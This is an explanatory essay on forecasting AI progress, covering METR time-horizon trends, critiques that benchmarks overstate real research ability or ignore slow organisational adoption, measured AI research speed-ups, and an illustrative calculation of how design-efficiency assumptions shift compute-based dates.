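### Extending a line of test scores

A forecaster can extend past results instead of modelling research. Single tests become too easy within a few years, but METR's time horizons made this possible over a long period. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, from steps that take a software developer a second to problems that can take an expert eight hours.

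METR first estimated a doubling every seven months. Starting from one hour in March 2025, that rate gives about seven hours by November 2026. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written when METR updated its estimates early in 2026, described the faster pace but predicted it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending. The pace had not slowed by November, when METR measured a doubling every 3.6 months.

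A trend line includes the effect of engineering effort without showing it separately. While METR was collecting its data, developers bought chips, hired researchers, built training environments and began to use agents. The trend will continue only if the combined effect of these efforts does. The line will bend up if agents speed up the work, and down if developers run out of specialists or money. Forecasters can't predict either change from the scores. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to about 167 hours, or a month of work, by September 2027. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it will reach that length in mid-2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete research projects lasting *months* by mid-2028.

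Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds newer data to support his objection that test scores overstate what models can do in real research. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, models were 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The time horizons predicted from general test scores were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length, because an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's skilled outsiders take.

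A constant 33-fold gap would matter little, because it equals five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, and forecasters could move their dates back by that much. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-task horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If so, messy work would have a slower trend of its own, and no fixed delay would correct the forecast. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish that the gap is growing.

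### When the slow work is outside the AI company

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that forecasters have focused too much on the engineers who invent AI methods. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing methods from building products with them, and both from the changes that organisations must make before a product is of much use. They expect those organisational changes to take decades, however quickly researchers invent new methods.

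Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around small motors at each machine and reorganised the work. Where mistakes are dangerous, testing slows adoption further, and with good reason. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Each customer has to pay separately for this kind of design effort, as with the business software that cost eleven times as much to install as to buy.

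Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied that people have taken up AI unusually fast, often without waiting for their employers. They added that the feedback loop in *AI 2027* runs inside AI companies, so it can start before anyone else reorganises. Anthropic's experience supports the second point, since its engineers changed how they work within about a year. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, stresses that METR studied only AI research, so its findings are no reason to stop expecting a lack of data to stall progress in other fields.

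In a joint article in late 2025, the two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system, if it came soon, would not be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when AI will be able to do the adapting itself. Until then, forecasts for AI research need a different allowance for design effort than forecasts for hospitals or factories.

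### Forecasts and measured speed-ups

The speed-up at Anthropic provided a rare early test of these forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. The comparable figure from METR's central estimate is 1.7. If AI's share of the acceleration is the same at both ends of METR's range, the figure could be from 1.2 to 2.1. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but METR's evidence does not rule it out, because his range overlaps the low end of METR's.

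The errors also went in the other direction. By Naam's account, one coding forecast published with *AI 2027* predicted that AI would complete software tasks several months long by late 2026, whereas METR measured 27 hours. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, with AI's contribution to research furthest behind. In November it put that contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The actual contribution did not change that much in three months. The team had little direct evidence in August, and METR later supplied some.

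The speed-up's implications for later years depend on its cause. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks better models add much more research labour than he had believed. He also argues that progress could not have doubled if compute strictly limited it, because only labour had grown faster. Compute could still become the limit later, so he became only moderately more confident that automated research would keep accelerating.

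Davidson's argument about compute holds only if growth in compute did not also speed up. METR ruled out such a speed-up only for training compute. Tadepalli considers compute for experiments a likely driver of the acceleration, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If they are right, some of what looks like easier design came from using more compute, and the acceleration will fade when budgets stop growing so fast. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much compute its experiments used each month.

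### One compute trend and three dates

The following example is an illustration, not a prediction. Suppose that some future system needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the best system at the end of 2026. Suppose also that training compute grows threefold a year, slower than the recent fivefold because budgets cannot keep rising at the old rate. If methods become *d* times as efficient each year, the wait in years is:

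log(10,000) / log(3 × *d*)

| Assumption about design effort | *d* | Wait | Illustrative date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements become harder to find | 1.5 | 6.1 years | February 2033 |
| Design continues at a steady pace | 3 | 4.2 years | March 2031 |
| Agents double the pace of design and keep it there | 9 | 2.8 years | October 2029 |

All three rows use the same hardware chart, but their dates span more than three years. The low value of *d* is close to the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured in small models, and the middle value is the rate Cunningham and colleagues used.

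Some design work doesn't fit into *d*. If the system also needs two years of recordings of experts at work, and nobody can tell what to record until the model exists, every date will be two years later. The assumed gap of 10,000 matters as much as the pace of design. With a gap of a million, every wait is 50% longer, and even the fastest assumption gives March 2031.
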